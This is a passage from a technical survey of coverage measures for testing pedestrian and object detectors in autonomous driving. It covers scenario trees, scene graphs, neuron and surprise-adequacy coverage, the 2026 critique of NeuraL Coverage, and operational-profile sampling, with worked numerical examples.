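A generator asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime street with only cars. *WM-Cov* therefore distinguishes requested coverage from realised coverage, which is the share of the requested items that the generated tests contain. In a trial with two driving systems and six descriptions, 304 of the 360 requested drives ran in full and the other 56 ran only in part. The trial did not separately check whether the pictures showed the requested rain or fog, and anyone testing a detector would have to check this.

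Simulated failures also need checking. Of 1,219 events in a simulator's logs, 690 were artefacts, such as emergency stops at a break in the map. Choosing 100 events for coverage alone yielded 17 genuine failures and 58 artefacts or other invalid cases, hardly better than choosing at random (15 and 55). A rule that also weighed risk, realism and the chance of an artefact found 99 genuine failures and no artefacts, at slightly lower coverage. Its scores penalised events already labelled as artefacts, so it was expected to avoid them. Even so, the poor yield from coverage alone suggests that a count of generated scenes may include many invalid ones.

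### Classes in a scenario tree

Schallau and colleagues use a tree to count scenario classes. Each node is a feature, such as "multi-lane road", and its branches are features that make sense only when it is present, such as "overtaking". Every node has a rule for how many of its branches can be present at once: exactly one, all, any number, or a number within set limits. A scenario class is one combination of features that these rules allow.

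The number of classes below a node $q$ follows from the numbers for its branches:

$$|q|=\sum_{G}\ \prod_{q'\in G}|q'|\qquad\qquad \text{class coverage}=\frac{\text{number of classes observed}}{|q_{\text{root}}|}$$

Here $G$ runs over every permitted set of branches, and a node without branches counts as 1. For example, a small tree might have light (day or night) and road type (single-lane or multi-lane), where a multi-lane road may also have overtaking, a lane change, both or neither. The multi-lane branch has four versions and the single-lane branch has one, so the two light conditions give ten combinations in total. A flat table of the same four two-valued factors has 16 rows, including six with overtaking or lane changes on a single-lane road, which the tree excludes without a separate list of constraints.

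Schallau and colleagues' main example is a T-junction where a car waits to turn left while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Three features can vary: whether the car turns or goes straight, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian crosses. That gives eight classes, so a single recorded drive covers 12.5% of them.

They then built a tree for city driving and applied it to 100 five-minute runs in CARLA, each with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They analysed each run once from every vehicle's viewpoint and cut the results into 113,767 segments, one for each junction or stretch of road. The segments total 1,104 hours of driving, but the runs lasted only about eight hours, so many segments show the same traffic from different vehicles.

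| Part of the tree | Class coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs (layers 1 and 2) | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in every environment | over 90% |
| Other road users (layer 4) | 72% |
| Layers 1, 2 and 4 together | 48% |
| Whole tree | 26% |

Roads and signs reached full coverage after 12,233 segments, but 3,702 of the about 5,000 classes in the whole tree never occurred. Ordinary traffic was repetitive, with three quarters of the segments falling into 15 of the 175 classes observed for layers 1, 2 and 4 together. Rare features explain some of the gaps. Overtaking appeared in 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads, and all five combinations of road-user features that never occurred there include overtaking.

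The 3,702 missing classes are too many to read through, so the group also lists pairs of features that never occurred together, such as overtaking at a red light or heavy traffic at a stop sign. An expert must decide whether each pair is a gap in the tests or hardly possible on the road. The tree's rules do not exclude every impossible class, so the total is an upper bound and 26% may understate the true coverage.

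The larger difficulty for a detector is that these classes describe stretches of driving rather than single images. A segment counts as "in a junction" if the car spent at least 80% of it there, and as "pedestrian crossed" if at any moment a pedestrian was in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. Most frames in a "pedestrian crossed" segment may therefore show no pedestrian. The features also come from the simulator's record of positions, so a pedestrian counts even if a lorry hides them from the camera. A tester could use the same kind of tree for single images, but would need to define its features by what the camera can see.

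### Types of scene graph

A scene graph describes one moment, so it fits a single camera frame better. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a directed graph whose nodes are the things in the scene and whose edges are the relations between them. Each node has a kind, such as van, and one node represents the car that carries the camera. Nodes and edges can also have attributes.

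Suppose a car is driving along the example street, with the parking strip on its right. The van stands from 9 to 14 metres ahead of the camera, and its near side is 1.5 metres to the right of the camera's line of travel. A child is just beyond the van, 15 metres ahead and 1.6 metres to the right. If she is 40 centimetres wide, the van's far corner hides about half of her. If "near" means 10 to 16 metres, as in *STADA*, the scene becomes a graph with five nodes and seven edges.

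| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| car | is in | lane |
| van | is in | parking strip |
| child | is in | parking strip |
| parking strip | is right of | lane |
| van | is near | car |
| child | is near | car |
| van | partly hides | child |

If the child stands instead on the camera's side of the van, 10.5 metres ahead and in full view, and the van stands from 11 to 16 metres ahead, six of the edges stay the same and only "partly hides" disappears. If the tester's vocabulary lacks that relation, both scenes have the same graph, and an image of the easy scene counts as covering the hard one. The options in Woodlief and colleagues' tool centre on distances, angles and lanes, so someone testing a detector may have to add "partly hides". The data needed to calculate it is often available. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (2025) builds one graph for each camera view of nuScenes, a public driving dataset,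 with the size and position of every labelled object and the distance, offsets and bearing between objects. A program can use these to calculate whether one object blocks the view of another.

Two graphs are of the same type if they differ only in the names of their nodes. Let $g(x)$ be the graph of image $x$, $\alpha$ a step that removes unwanted detail, square brackets the type of a graph, and $R$ the list of required types. The coverage of a test set $D$ is then

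$$\text{graph coverage}(D)=\frac{|\{[\alpha(g(x))]:x\in D\}\cap R|}{|R|}$$

An image has only one type under this definition, and adding a bicycle at the far end of the street changes that type. Testers can instead make $R$ a list of small patterns and count each pattern as covered if it occurs within an image's graph, so that one busy image can cover several patterns.

For the example street, let $R$ contain every pattern in which a tree or a parked car, van or bus partly hides an adult or a child who is near or far, which gives $4\times2\times2=16$ patterns. The scene with the half-hidden child covers one of them, "van partly hides near child", or 6.25% of the list, while the scene with the child in full view covers none.

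### Graphs of real and simulated traffic

*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo et al., 2024) introduced spatial semantic scene coverage, which groups camera inputs by type of scene graph. In simulated tests on camera-based vehicles, it separated failure-causing inputs better than existing techniques did. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025) explains how to compare ways of grouping by calculating what percentage of the new failures found in testing belong to types absent from the training data. A high percentage is good only if there are few types, because giving every image its own type would produce 100%. The study is closer to detector testing than the work on drives is, but it concerns failures of camera-based driving systems, and those failures are not necessarily missed objects.

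In simulation, the program can read the graph from the simulator's state. Extracting a graph from real images is harder, and Woodlief and colleagues report shortcomings as well as promise when they apply the method to public datasets. Their 2025 paper describes two faults in RoadScene2Vec, a tool that extracts graphs from road images. The tool assumes that every road has three lanes and puts whatever is on the left of the picture into the left lane, and it makes mistakes in recognising objects. Few alternatives are ready to use. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still relies on RoadScene2Vec for real video, and Toledo has tried models that process both images and text.

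The recognition errors create a circular problem for detector testing. If the program that draws the graphs misses the half-hidden child, the graph has no child in it, and the image counts as an empty street. Coverage would then be least reliable in the scenes that are hard for a detector. Building the graphs from human labels or a simulator avoids this problem but limits the method to labelled or rendered images.

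*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) uses graph patterns to compare simulated traffic with real traffic. Each node is a road user, and each edge shows whether one road user follows another, drives alongside it or comes from the opposite direction. Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 patterns by hand, each with two to five road users, and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset from six US cities, and in 2,050 scenes simulated in CARLA.

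| Pattern | Argoverse | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

The simulated scenes contained too much simple following and too few complicated intersections. Mühlenstädt and Bause also report an overall node coverage of 62%. This seems to be the share of road users who belong to at least one pattern. If so, it measures how well the 18 patterns describe the traffic more than how well either dataset covers the patterns. The study used recorded tracks of road users, not camera images, so its results show which traffic a test set lacks but not whether a model would detect it.

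### Situations and whole drives

A situation is narrower than a scene. It consists of the circumstances that matter to a road user's next decision, given that road user's goals. The half-hidden child is part of the situation for a car going straight on but hardly for one about to turn left before the van, although the camera image may be the same. Situation coverage is

$$\text{situation coverage}=\frac{\text{number of different situations that the tests produced}}{\text{number of situations in the defined space}}$$

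It mostly concerns whole driving systems, because a detector has no goals. It could still help a tester decide which misses count as failures.

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured situation coverage on a simulated straight road 99 metres long, with one to five pedestrians. A test was "interesting" if a pedestrian entered the car's path while a collision was still avoidable. When there were few pedestrians, those better at making decisions produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage. The simulation stopped each test as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for new situations to arise. Higher coverage therefore partly reflected more time spent on uneventful driving.

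*STADA* also concerns whole drives. Saha and colleagues took rules from Virginia's driving laws, such as those on overtaking a bicycle, and worked out every distinct graph that would make a rule apply. Of the 21 graphs, 15 were physically possible. With 80 simulations for each of two driving systems, their method produced 12 of the 15. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, produced five.

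The three graphs that *STADA* failed to produce show how testing a driving system differs from testing a detector. One required two vehicles to reach an intersection in the same frame. Another required the system under test to overtake in the opposing lane, which neither system did. Someone testing a detector needs only an image of that moment, and can place both vehicles at the intersection by hand.

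### Too many graphs

One objection is that there are too many types of graph to cover. Suppose there is only one kind of object and the only relation is whether two objects are near each other. Five objects can then form 34 different graphs, and ten can form about 12 million. Adding more kinds of object and more relations makes the number much larger. Most types would never appear in any test set, so the coverage figure would be close to zero and give a tester no guidance.

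The usual way to limit the number of possible scene graphs is to make them more abstract. In one of Woodlief and colleagues' examples, the full graph of a simulated scene has dozens of nodes for points on the road surface, and a simpler version replaces them with a few for lanes and roads. Testers can also ignore objects beyond a certain distance or sort exact distances into a few bins. Saha and colleagues limit the number of objects of each kind, discard self-contradictory graphs and remove duplicates. They also list only graphs that a rule mentions. Their rule language can express 110 of the 114 applicable rules in one chapter of Virginia's driving code, so traffic law provides much of the list. But traffic rules mostly cover how a driver should treat a cyclist they have already seen, so they are a poor source of scenes in which the cyclist is hard to see.

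Every abstraction treats some different images as the same. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) objects to scenario coverage for this reason, since many situations can occur within one scenario. For example, Mühlenstädt and Bause found that both their datasets contained the pattern of a vehicle ahead with another alongside, but that very few of the simulated scenes had the vehicle alongside travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second, a gap that counting patterns would have missed.

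This method of simplifying graphs could cause a different problem for a detector. If three cars drive in a row, the method keeps the edges between neighbours and drops the edge between the first and last cars, because the other two imply it. This loses little for planning a route through traffic. But the remaining edges do not show whether the last car's camera can see the first car past the middle one, because that is a relation between all three cars.

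The biggest loss in road graphs is information about appearance. They seldom include contrast, glare, clothing or the number of pixels a person occupies, all of which affect whether a detector succeeds. All of the main *STADA* simulations took place in one town at noon under a clear sky, so the method reached 80% coverage without any night scenes. Testers can add light and weather as attributes of the graph, but each one multiplies the number of types again. Removing relations to compensate reduces the graph to the flat table of objects and conditions that testers started from.

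Woodlief argues in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* that current perception tests do not cover the full range of varied and realistic inputs, and proposes generating new tests from real sensor data. Starting from real images preserves the textures and lighting that a graph omits. A tester can then use the graph to choose which objects to combine and where to put them.

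## The case for covering the network's internal activity

Tables of factors and scene graphs contain only what people thought to include. A detector learns from pixels and may rely on something nobody listed, such as the texture of a coat or the shadow under a car. Researchers who favour internal coverage therefore judge a test set by the activity it produces inside the network.

There is a sound mathematical argument for covering a network's internal activity. A network calculates its boxes from the activity of its neurons, so two images that produced exactly the same activity would get the same boxes, however different the scenes look to a person. Two images that look alike may also produce very different activity, in which case a tester needs both. Pei and colleagues found a steering network that correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly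 darker version. A table that records lighting as "day" or "night" would put both images in the same row.

A computer can also record internal activity without labels, so a developer could search millions of unlabelled frames from a fleet and pay to label only those that add new activity. Coverage measured this way is also specific to one detector. Bosch's 21 tests cover every pair of conditions whichever detector runs on them, but two detectors with different training may well have different weaknesses.

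### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017 as a replacement for code coverage. They compared a neuron to a statement in a program and counted it as covered if its output exceeded a threshold for at least one test input. Write $a_n(x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on image $x$, $N$ for the set of neurons and $\theta$ for the threshold. Then

$$\text{neuron coverage}(D)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ a_n(x)>\theta\ \text{for at least one } x\in D\}|}{|N|}$$

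The ten random inputs that executed every line of code activated at most about 33% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, and under 4% in the steering networks. Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, could therefore still increase with further tests.

Pei and colleagues explain why low coverage matters using an imagined network that sorts images into faces and cars. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. Random photographs will rarely activate both strongly, so a tester may never learn that the network misclassifies a red-nosed clown as a car. The example also shows a weakness in neuron coverage, which counts each neuron separately. A photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would together cover both neurons, leaving the clown untested.

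Consider a layer with three neurons and a test set of four images.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 1, at least one image activates A and at least one activates B, but none activates C, so neuron coverage is 2/3, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.1, the first image alone reaches 100%. With a threshold of 3, all four images together reach only 33%. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) reports that the group that adapted MC/DC to networks reached full coverage with only 25 random images of digits, after giving each inactive neuron a random value between 0 and 0.1.

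Pei and colleagues used thresholds from 0 to 0.75 in different experiments. Where layers had different output ranges, they rescaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. The most active neuron in a layer then always has a value of 1 and counts as covered, even if the whole layer barely responds to the image.

They also used the measure to generate tests. Their program starts with an image $x$ that several networks with the same job all assign to class $c$. It then changes the image step by step to increase

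$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2\,a_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s score for class $c$, $j$ is one network chosen at random, and $n$ is a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first two terms push network $j$ to disagree with the others, and the last pushes neuron $n$ over its threshold. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the program needs no labels. In three trials on handwritten digits, including the last term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and produced images that differed more from the originals, but 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this a good exchange, because many disagreements can share one cause.

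As evidence that a network's internal activity reflects the content of an image, one study compared pairs of images in a digit network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 of these in common, and images of different digits had 46. But the network was trained to tell digits apart, so this difference doesn't show that images it handles correctly and images it gets wrong will also activate different neurons.

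### Sections, extremes and pairs

A neuron that is either "active" or "inactive" loses most of the information in its output. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, divided the range more finely. They first run the training images and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. They then divide the range between these into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1,\dots,S^n_k$ and count how many of them the test images reach:

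$$\text{k-multisection coverage}(D)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{i:\ a_n(x)\in S^n_i\ \text{for at least one } x\in D\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

Suppose all three neurons in the example ranged from 0 to 4 on the training images, and let $k=4$. The test images reach three sections for A (0–1, 1–2 and 3–4), two for B (0–1 and 2–3) and one for C (0–1). Coverage is 6/12, or 50%. With $k=2$ it would be 5/6, or 83%.

The size of the test set limits this figure. An image gives each neuron one output, which falls in at most one of that neuron's $k$ sections, so $m$ images cannot cover more than $m/k$ of the sections. For 5,000 images on ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 94,000 neurons, *DeepGauge* reports 43.0% coverage when $k$ is 1,000 and 22.8% when $k$ is 10,000. The maximum possible coverage in the second case was 50%.

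Image 4 drives neuron A to 4.8, above anything in training, so that output falls into no section. Neuron boundary coverage counts such extremes by giving each neuron two regions to cover, one above its training range and one below. The example covers one of six, or 17%. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and gives one of three, or 33%. ReLU outputs never fall below zero, so if a neuron's output was zero for some training image, no test can cover its lower region. If this is true of every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. The limits are also sensitive to outliers, since one odd training image can set them. *DeepGauge* tries moving them outwards by up to one standard deviation, which cut boundary coverage on the ordinary ResNet-50 test images from 4.1% to 0.9%.

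In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) returned to active and inactive neurons but required tests to cover combinations of these states, which addresses the problem of the clown. Their main measure is $t$-way coverage, taken from combinatorial testing, with a layer's neurons as the factors and "on" and "off" as the values. They count any output above zero as "on", but the figures here use the example's threshold of 1. A and B show three of their four patterns (they are never both off), while A with C and B with C show two each because C is always off. Pairwise coverage is therefore 7/12, or 58%. A stricter version counts only the pairs of neurons that show all four patterns, which gives zero here.

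The number of patterns grows quickly with layer size. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about two million patterns, whereas the layers in the trial had between 32 and 84 neurons. Stopping at pairs is also harder to justify, because the failure records behind the interaction rule don't show how many neurons it takes to make a detector miss someone.

Many variants followed. Guo and colleagues list more than 40 measures of internal coverage, some of which trace paths through several layers or count only neurons that matter to the decision. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six of the best-known measures and applies it to small image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground.

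### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) measures how much the network's activity on an image differs from its activity in training, which counting sections doesn't record. It compares the whole list of a layer's outputs, $a(x)$, with the lists that the training images produced. The paper proposes that a test set should range from familiar images to surprising ones.

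One version estimates how densely the training images crowd around $a(x)$. If $\hat f(x)$ is that density, then

$$\text{LSA}(x)=-\log \hat f(x)$$

so an image in an empty region gets a high value. The other version uses distances and needs classes. Suppose the network classifies $x$ as a pedestrian. Let $x_a$ be the training image with the closest activity among those it also classifies as pedestrians, and $x_b$ the training image closest to $x_a$ among those it classifies as something else. Then

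$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

If an image is at distance 2 from the nearest known pedestrian, and that pedestrian is at distance 4 from the nearest non-pedestrian, the surprise is 2/4, or 0.5. A surprise of 1 or more means the image is at least as far from the nearest known pedestrian as that pedestrian is from the nearest non-pedestrian.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values from 0 to a limit $U$ into equal buckets and measures the share that contain at least one image. Four images with values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 fill three of the four buckets when $U=2$, which is 75%. With $U=4$ and buckets of the same width, they fill three of eight, or 38%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo need a limit because surprise values have no maximum. A traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for a network that classifies animals, but the developer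 would learn nothing useful from testing it. They leave the choice of $U$ to the tester.

The measure also reduces each image to one number. Images of a pedestrian in fog and a pedestrian carrying a ladder may both score 0.9, and once one is in the test set, the other adds no coverage.

Computation time is another obstacle, because every test image has to be compared with a large number of training images. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents a program that gives the same results in up to 97% less time. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) introduces a version of the measure that takes less computation. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activity lies from the training average relative to the usual spread in that direction, so it needs only the average and the spread, not every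 training image.

### NeuraL Coverage and the 2026 critique

Research on these measures slowed in 2021, which Guo and colleagues connect with growing doubts about whether they were reliable. That year Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that earlier researchers had chosen the wrong unit. Neurons in a layer work together, and an "inactive" one can still affect the result, so a tester should look at how the outputs of the whole layer are distributed. Their measure, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), uses the covariance $\sigma_{ij}$ between neurons $i$ and $j$, which is large when their outputs vary a lot and move together. For $i=j$ it is the variance of one neuron. With $m_l$ neurons in layer $l$,

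$$\text{NLC}(D)=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\sigma_{ij}|$$

For the example layer this gives 0.55, and over half of it comes from the variance of neuron A. The tester does not have to choose a threshold, $k$ or $U$.

Yuan and colleagues compared the measures on three test sets. The first was an ordinary test set, which they thought should obviously score highest. The second was the same size but consisted of many copies of just 100 of those images with random noise added, and the third had ten times as many noisy copies. Most earlier measures gave the largest set the highest score, but NLC ranked the ordinary set first on every image classifier they tested. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, NLC gave the ordinary set a score of 6,006 and the other two sets 113 and 11.

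In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues disputed that NLC is a coverage measure. (Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had introduced surprise adequacy, one of the measures NLC outscored.) The paper's main objection is that adding tests can lower the score. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

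Yuan and colleagues noticed this problem and update the score only when it rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two images don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score ends at 62.5. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet.

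NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell how close a score of 6,006 is to complete coverage. And although NLC is meant to describe every layer, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in all the cases that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined. This can happen because NLC depends on the scale of each layer's outputs. If all the outputs of a ReLU layer were ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the network would give the same answers, but that layer's contribution to NLC would be a hundred times larger. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately. They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs occupy. But the determinant is zero whenever one neuron never varies or the layer has at least as many neurons as there are images.

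The rest of the critique concerns the supposedly obvious rankings, where the evidence is less decisive. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compared a network's average activity on the full CIFAR-10 test set with its average activity on noisy copies of 100 images. The average for copies of 100 random images was very close to that for the full set (a divergence of 0.00006, where 0 means identical), while the average for copies of 100 similar images was much further away (0.011). They conclude that noisy copies need not be less diverse. But an average hardly changes when a rare kind of image disappears, and testing a pedestrian detector on noisy copies of 100 street scenes still covers only those 100 scenes.

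Their other counter-experiment tested Yuan and colleagues' assumption that slightly altered images which don't change the network's answers make a weaker test set than ordinary images. It used 101 mutants, which are copies of a network with deliberate faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the mutants and the altered ones exposed 46. This is enough to refute the assumption as a general rule, but a difference of two mutants doesn't show that altered images are better.

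Yuan and colleagues already partly defend NLC in their paper, arguing that coverage of a network is not comparable to coverage of a program and that developers should simply try to make NLC as high as they can. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues accept that NLC could guide a test generator, apart from the problem of falling scores, and they find no fault with the design of the experiment on this use. The objections about order and the missing maximum still rule out using NLC to decide when a test set is complete.

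### Coverage in embedding space

Testers can also look for gaps among the images without using the detector. They first turn each image into an embedding, a short list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, can produce one. DataEval's *Coverage*, part of the documentation of a tool for checking datasets, then draws the smallest ball around each image that contains 30 images. If $r_{30}(x)$ is the radius of that ball and $\rho$ a limit chosen by the tester, image $x$ is uncovered when

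$$r_{30}(x)>\rho$$

The documentation gives the example of a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. Checking the labels would show enough cows, but the balls around the beach images would be large. The tool doesn't show why an image is uncovered, so a person has to look at the image and work out what is rare about it.

Instead of fixing $\rho$, the tester can mark a set percentage of images, those with the largest balls, as uncovered. Every dataset then has uncovered images, however good it is, so the result is useful as a list of images to inspect but not as a pass criterion. More seriously, the method only examines images in the dataset. If two images show cows on beaches, it can flag both, but it cannot detect that such images are missing altogether. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe a related method that avoids this limit by compressing images into a few learned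 features and checking which combinations of feature values are missing, as combinatorial testers do with named conditions.

### What changes for a detector

Most of these measures were designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image, whereas a detector gives many, often at several scales. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, predicts boxes on three grids. For a 416 × 416 pixel image, the grids have 13, 26 and 52 cells per side, and the finest grid is for the smallest objects.

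The tester first has to decide what counts as a neuron. A layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image. If every position counts separately, a layer with 256 filters on the finest grid, which has 2,704 cells, has about 692,000 neurons. A pedestrian walking across the picture then keeps covering new neurons even though the same filters respond. Averaging each filter's output over all positions removes this effect, but a distant pedestrian who fills only four cells hardly changes the average. One measure in Guo and colleagues' survey counts a filter as active only if more than half its positions give a positive output, so a filter that responds only to small pedestrians would almost never count as active.

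Images with many objects cause a similar problem. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, applied neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage to YOLOv3 on pictures of crowds, and found no evidence that the measures helped make it more robust. They calculated one figure per image from all the neurons. If the detector finds 19 people and misses the twentieth, the activity caused by the 19 still counts towards coverage. A tester could instead record only the activity around each labelled person, on the grid that should have detected them, and report each grid separately. This would show whether the tests exercise the part of the network that finds small pedestrians, but it would require labels, which the original measures do not.

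Distance-based surprise also has to change for object detection, because an image with three cars and a pedestrian has no single class. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* adapts surprise to a related task, dividing road images into separate objects for a self-driving car.

Some misses happen after the network has finished, so no measure of neuron activity can detect them. For example, when two people stand close together, the network may draw a correct box around each, and non-maximum suppression may then delete one because the boxes overlap.

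### Failures on activity already covered

Even a classifier can fail on an image that adds nothing to coverage. Suppose a fifth image in the example gives outputs of 3.6, 2.9 and 0.1. Each output falls in a section that the first four images reached, and the on/off pattern is the same as for images 2 and 4. Neuron, k-multisection, boundary and pairwise coverage do not change, so a tester choosing images by any of these measures would leave this one out, even if the detector misses the pedestrian in it.

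Neuron coverage measures count neurons singly or in small groups, but the network's output depends on all of them at once. For example, if the activation ranges of three neurons are each divided into four sections, there are 64 joint combinations. Four well-chosen images can bring k-multisection coverage to 100% and still leave 60 of those combinations untested.

Yuan and colleagues showed the effect in real networks. They altered tens of thousands of CIFAR-10 training images by small amounts calculated to cause errors, and over 98% of the altered images did so. The table gives the k-multisection coverage that each set added to that of the training images.

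| Network | Ordinary test images | Altered images, first method | Altered images, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 7.5% | 0% | 0.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the altered images caused errors, but they reached almost no new sections. Boundary coverage rose by 2% to 14% because the alterations pushed some neurons outside their training range. But when Yuan and colleagues used the first method to alter 1,000 images without changing the network's answers, boundary coverage still rose by 1% to 3%, more than it did for 10,000 ordinary test images. The alterations therefore raised boundary coverage whether or not they caused errors.

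Ordinary code coverage has the same limitation, since a line that works for one input can fail for another. But a programmer can read an unexecuted line and work out which input would reach it, whereas a tester who learns that no test image has driven neuron C above 1 doesn't know what kind of image would. The missing image could show a cyclist at dusk or a pattern of static that no camera will record.

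## The case for sampling as in real use

A test set can reach full coverage under any of the criteria so far without giving the developer an estimate of how often the detector will miss someone in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a test of a learned system has to establish this rate. A programmer can trace a failed test to a faulty line of code and correct it, but nobody can locate the fault in a network that misclassifies a panda as a gibbon. Every network makes some mistakes, so one failed test is no reason to reject it, and a customer may well accept a system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases. To check whether a system meets that standard, testers need many images, with each kind of scene appearing as often as it will in use.

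### Two testers and one classifier

Wiesbrock's example is a system that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time. Two experienced testers each try it on 1,000 images. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The first would accept the system and the second would reject it, although both measured correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the accuracy is

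$$\frac{3\times 85\%+4\times 95\%}{7}=90.7\%.$$

Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the separate results for dogs and cats by 3/7 and 4/7.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, looked for the same effect in an object detector, using COCO, a large public photo collection. They compared random samples with test sets chosen to cover all pairs, triples or four-way combinations of a few kinds of content, such as people and vehicles. The stricter the criterion, the less the test set resembled the detector's training data, and the combinatorial sets did not reproduce the developer's quality figures.

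In a second experiment, the researchers tested a network that recognises pedestrian attributes and has a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. A test set that weighted every combination of attributes equally gave a clearly different accuracy. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the result much closer to the reported one, and modelling how attributes depend on each other brought it closer still. Using the researchers' own estimates of the frequencies instead of those from the dataset made little difference.

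Both experiments used test images from the training data and treated the developer's figure as the correct answer. They show that the mix of images changes the score, which Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) also found in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*. But neither experiment shows that a proportional sample predicts how a detector will perform on the road.

### Operational profiles

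Reliability engineers call a description of how often each input occurs in use an operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define a classifier's failure rate by it. If $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability density of input $x$ in use, and $I(x)$ is 1 when the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, then

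$$p=\int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx .$$

For a detector, $I(x)$ would be 1 whenever the output fails the test's pass rule. The delivery van from earlier has a higher $p$ than a car driven mostly by day because its $\mathrm{Op}$ differs.

Software engineers have long chosen tests to match real use, a practice called operational testing. *DeepSample* (2024) traces it to Cleanroom software engineering, which used it to estimate how reliable a program would be after release. Dong and colleagues distinguish such assessment testing from debug testing, which tries to expose as many failures as possible. In 2021 they knew of only two studies that had used an operational profile to test neural networks.

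Nobody can write down $\mathrm{Op}$ for every possible image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate the classifier's reliability in each, and add up the results, weighted by the profile. They describe their solutions to the shortage of labelled data and the size of the input space as preliminary. Wiesbrock divides the operational design domain (ODD) by named conditions instead of pixels.

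### A probabilistic ontology, step by step

Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology and builds one for automatic trains. It starts from an ordinary ontology of tracks, signals, weather and road users. The engineer divides every property into classes, such as "snow" or "no rain", so that each possible situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes. These combinations partition the ODD, and each is an abstract test case.

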